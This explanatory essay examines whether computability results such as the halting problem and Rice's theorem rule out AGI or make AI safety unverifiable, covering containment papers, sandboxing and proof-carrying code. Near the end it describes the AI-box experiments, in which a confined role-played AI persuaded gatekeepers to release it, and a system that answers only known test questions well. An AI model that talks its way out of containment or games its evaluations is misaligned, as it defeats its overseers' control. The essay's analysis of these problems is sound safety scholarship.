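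This is a good objection to the definition, but it doesn't rule out AGI in the ordinary sense. Nobody has shown that people can answer every halting question, and nobody has yet answered the one about Antihydra. If general intelligence required the ability to answer them all, we would have no reason to think people were generally intelligent, unless Lucas and Penrose were right about the mind.

Majumdar accepts that humans are not general in any formal sense, since we are good at the kinds of tasks our surroundings have prepared us for. Majumdar defines a system's generality relative to a range of tasks, how often each task occurs, a measure of success, and limits on time and other resources. The halting theorem doesn't prevent a machine from matching people by such a standard.

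Andreas Keller makes a subtler argument on the blog Against Professional Philosophy about whether AI could take over programming completely. Suppose an AI system writes programs to order and never delivers a wrong one. We can adapt Keller's argument to orders for programs that take a whole number, always finish, and output a whole number:

1. Give the system every possible order, working on all of them in turn, and list the programs it delivers.
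2. One of the orders is: "Write a program that takes a number n, runs the nth program on the list with input n, and adds 1 to the result."
3. Suppose the system fills this order correctly. Then the program it delivers is on the list, say at number k.
4. With input k, this program has to output one more than its own output, which is impossible.
5. So the system never fills the order, although a human programmer could do it in a few lines.

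Keller concludes that every programming algorithm must leave some orders unfilled or get some wrong. He grants that someone can fix each gap or mistake, but holds that no algorithm could fix all of them on its own, "unlike creative humans". The theorem doesn't support this comparison. To know that the new program always finishes, the programmer in step 5 has to assume that the AI system never delivers a wrong program. Nobody has shown that people could fill every order, either. Even with such gaps, a system could replace all of an employer's programmers if it handled the orders the employer actually places.

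An algorithm works with a fixed, finite set of symbols, but those symbols can form infinitely many texts, including ones that express new concepts. This undermines a different argument against artificial general intelligence, that an algorithm can't reach any idea its symbols don't already express, so an AI that knew only Newton's physics could never arrive at the idea that time is relative. Einstein explained relative time in ordinary German and standard mathematical notation, and a universal Turing machine needs only two symbols to run any program.

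### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible, but their main argument doesn't depend on the halting theorem. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets it out, in outline, as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
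3. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system well enough.
5. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if its behaviour can depend on its whole history, not just its last few steps. Averaging over time also loses information about such a system. They infer that no predictive model can fit the data it produces. Turbulence in a fluid is one of their simplest examples.

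Rapaport objects that they show only that no *known* mathematics can model such systems. They say they mean "impossible" in the sense that solving the halting problem is impossible, but they give no comparable proof. To rule out a future mathematical breakthrough, they appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

Rapaport also rejects the second step. An AGI needs abilities within the human range, and it can get them by any method. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." An AGI also doesn't need perfect predictions. People get by in a complex world with incomplete models of it, and they have accidents when they drive.

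In the book, Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, having learned to do so from text, without a model of the brain. This counts against the second step, on which the whole argument depends. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) nevertheless defends the book's thesis against two objections. One is that brains are physical systems and a computer can in principle do whatever a physical system does. The other is that rising benchmark scores show machines acquiring general abilities.

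### Does a shared limit keep machines close to us?

Even if AGI is possible, the same theorems would apply to it as to us, at least if our own reasoning is computable. Machines might still get far ahead of people, because two reasoners under the same limit can differ greatly in ability, just as a rocket is much faster than a snail though neither can exceed the speed of light.

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems quickly design better and better successors, is impossible. One of his reasons was the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats random guessing when we average over all possible problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the real world doesn't present us with all possible problems equally often. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence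 Research Institute, where logical induction comes from.)

His example is predicting a coin. Suppose twelve tosses have come up HTTHTTHTTHTT, where H is heads and T is tails. Here are the probabilities that three methods give for heads on the next toss:

| Method | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| Always answer 73% | 73% |
| Laplace's rule: add 1 to the number of heads, and divide by the number of tosses plus 2 | 5/14, or about 36% |
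| A person who notices the pattern | close to 100% |

If every sequence of tosses were equally likely, none of these methods would be useful. In a world with patterns, Laplace's rule works in more situations than a fixed answer does, and a person works in more situations than Laplace's rule. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method that ranks above all three. It considers every program that could have produced the sequence and gives more weight to shorter ones, but no computer can carry it out exactly. The other three methods all fall short of this ideal, yet they differ greatly from one another, and nothing suggests that people are close to it.

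Yudkowsky notes that people who use Gödel's theorem to argue against AGI are usually asked why their argument doesn't also rule out human intelligence. Similarly, he asks anyone who argues that machines can't far surpass us why the argument doesn't also show that humans can't far surpass chimpanzees. He calls one version of the mistake "bounded, therefore harmless", because something can be finite and still be deadly, as a supernova's heat would be to a person in a fireproof suit.

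Another argument is based on program size. A program that correctly decides halting for all programs up to a certain size must be at least roughly that size itself. A closed system, one that receives nothing from outside, can't increase the length of the shortest program that would produce it. So it seems that an AI couldn't improve itself without outside information.

Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity and Intelligence* that the theorem sets an upper limit and that real programs fall far below it. He would be astonished if any 500-state Turing machine could decide halting for all machines with up to 50 states. Programs could therefore improve a great deal without reaching the limit.

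The length of the shortest program is also a poor measure of ability. Adding random digits to a system increases this length without making the system any better at mathematics. A program of a few hundred bits might simulate a universe in which vast civilisations evolve. By this measure those civilisations would be simpler than the person who wrote the program, though they could do far more. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind without senses would still face limits and shouldn't, for example, be able to find the 100th Busy Beaver number.

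### Hard problems and small advantages

A related argument relies on running time instead of undecidability. Many important problems get so much harder as they grow that a much more powerful computer can solve only slightly larger cases. An AI might therefore gain little from being more intelligent than us.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that the theorems behind this argument are usually about exact solutions in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a standard example of a hard problem, but researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. For 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route within 0.05% of the shortest. Chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and machines beat the best human players at both. A small advantage on each task can also add up to a large one over many tasks.

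The essay quotes a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam. He says that if the difficulty of designing an intelligent system grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. This figure assumes that the team, whose intelligence counts as 1, can only build a system of intelligence 1. An AI of intelligence 2 could then only build a system of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is 70% of its own. But in Naam's example the team has already built a system of intelligence 2. By the same square rule, the AI could build a successor of intelligence about 2.8 in the time the team took, which is 40% more intelligent than the AI.

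People also make the opposite mistake of inferring that, because humans and AI systems can compute the same things in principle, humans could understand anything an AI could. Gwern replies that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might understand human civilisation, but no such ant exists.

### Rice's theorem

The claim that nobody can verify what an AI will do is the one most closely connected to the halting problem. It usually relies on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on a program's *behaviour*, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. "Doubles every number it receives" is such a property, while "is less than a page long" isn't. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

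Here is the proof, with doubling as the example:

1. Suppose a program R could decide, for every program, whether it doubles every number.
2. Take any program p and input x. Write a new program M that, given a number y, first runs p on x. If that run finishes, M outputs twice y.
3. If p halts on x, M doubles every number. If p doesn't halt on x, M never outputs anything, so it doesn't double any number.
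4. So R's answer about M tells us whether p halts on x.
5. This would solve the halting problem, so R can't exist.

The same proof works for any other property of behaviour that a program that never outputs anything lacks. In step 2, instead of doubling y, M runs some program that has the property. If a program that never outputs anything has the property, we can apply the proof to the opposite property.

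Rice's theorem doesn't show that any property is rare or impossible to achieve. For example, no program can decide which programs double their input, but a program that does so is easy to write. Some people are therefore mistaken when they argue that no system makes nearly optimal choices in every situation because no program can decide which systems do.

### Can we tell whether a program is harmful?

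*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, applies this kind of argument to advanced AI. Given any program p, one can write a second program that runs p in isolation and then does something harmful. The second program does harm if and only if p halts. A procedure that could decide, for every program, whether it is harmful would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

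*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that people need to check only the programs they want to use, not every program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is clearly harmless. Similarly, we can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers can also write programs in a way that makes them easier to prove things about, and they have formally verified an entire operating system.

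Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They assumed a superintelligent machine could run any program, so predicting the machine would mean predicting every program. CSER answered that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That answer is less reassuring now that AI coding agents routinely write and run new programs.

A better approach is to run the AI's programs inside another program that, for example, never lets them connect to the internet. We can then prove that no connection takes place by examining only the outer program, whatever the inner programs do and whether or not they halt.

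This works only for harms that a simple rule can block. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) describes experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a text chat and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him. He succeeded in three of five attempts. The gatekeepers who released him could read everything he wrote and still made the wrong decision, so the failures did not depend on the halting problem.

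### Properties that depend on how a program works

Fox also argues that Rice's theorem may not apply to the properties we care about, because they depend on more than a program's outputs. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would hardly seem intelligent, even if its answers were excellent. A self-driving bus heading for a cliff has to act within a second. A program might also write a secret into its memory and erase it before giving a harmless output, letting anyone watching the memory steal the secret.

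Two programs can give the same outputs while differing in all these ways, so Rice's theorem can't show that such properties are undecidable. Fox concludes that Alfonseca and colleagues haven't ruled out a procedure that could recognise every safe machine.

But some properties that Rice's theorem doesn't cover are undecidable too. The robot guard's question about the engineer's switch software is an example, even though that software always responds quickly. A time limit makes a question decidable only if the possible inputs are limited as well. A program can then try all of them, but that may take far too long.

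Majumdar uses an argument like Rice's to conclude that no computable procedure can correctly certify which systems are AGIs. Majumdar infers that an AI can't rely on certifying itself as it improves. But Majumdar's definition of AGI includes a budget of time and other resources, so Fox's point applies here too, and Rice's theorem alone doesn't establish the conclusion.

### Verifying systems that change themselves

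Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the obstacle returns however we try to get around it. One approach relies on the fact that real computers are finite. In 2025 Melo and colleagues proposed restricting AI to machines that are guaranteed to halt, which we could in principle check exhaustively.

Gumbau Mezquita agrees that we can check any one finite system in this way, but notes that the search may be hopelessly long, as it is for chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions, and that the result covers only that system. Suppose a program simulates p for as many steps as its memory allows and does harm if p halts within those steps. We can check the program on a computer of any given size, but it is safe on computers of every size if and only if p never halts. So no procedure can decide, for every program,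 whether it is safe on computers of every size.

The second half of the paper is about AI systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no procedure can decide for every system whether its next version will have the same status, safe or unsafe, as the present one. The paper concludes that we can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which it describes as narrow AI.

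This conclusion about systems we know to be safe now goes further than the theorem, which covers systems that are already unsafe. In the paper's example, a system counts as safe if it finishes on every input, and each modification makes it run forever on every input except 0. Every safe system therefore predictably becomes unsafe at the next step. Other rules of modification do make the prediction impossible, but the theorem doesn't show that all of them do.

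A system's behaviour can also keep changing while a proof about it remains valid. For example, an AI might learn new things every day while a fixed filter that it can't alter blocks certain commands. Gumbau Mezquita lists such filters under the name *shielding* and accepts that the theorem may not apply to a system restricted in this way. But such a system can't improve itself in every possible way, and how much ability it would lose is a practical question outside the scope of the halting theorem.

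### AI systems that check other AI systems

Gumbau Mezquita also considers having one AI supervise another, but argues that any supervisor capable of checking an AGI must itself be an AGI, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end. The argument is weak because it assumes the supervisor must be as capable as the system it checks. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a fairly simple program can check proofs that only a far more capable system could find.

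An AI could therefore be required to prove that an action is safe before taking it, an approach called *proof-carrying code*. Gumbau Mezquita points out that the AI could not then take some safe actions because their proofs are too long. This limit may be acceptable for high-stakes actions. The harder task is to state precisely what "safe" means, since a checker can only confirm that an action meets the definition it is given.

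Without such proofs, developers have to rely largely on tests. The paper shows that for any finite set of tests, a system could give good answers to exactly those questions and bad answers to all others. The proof relies on there being infinitely many possible questions, not on the halting theorem. It also assumes that the testers look only at the system's answers. If they could read its program, they might find the list of test questions inside. A large neural network is very difficult to read in this way, so in practice the limits of testing are a more serious obstacle to verifying AI than Rice's theorem.
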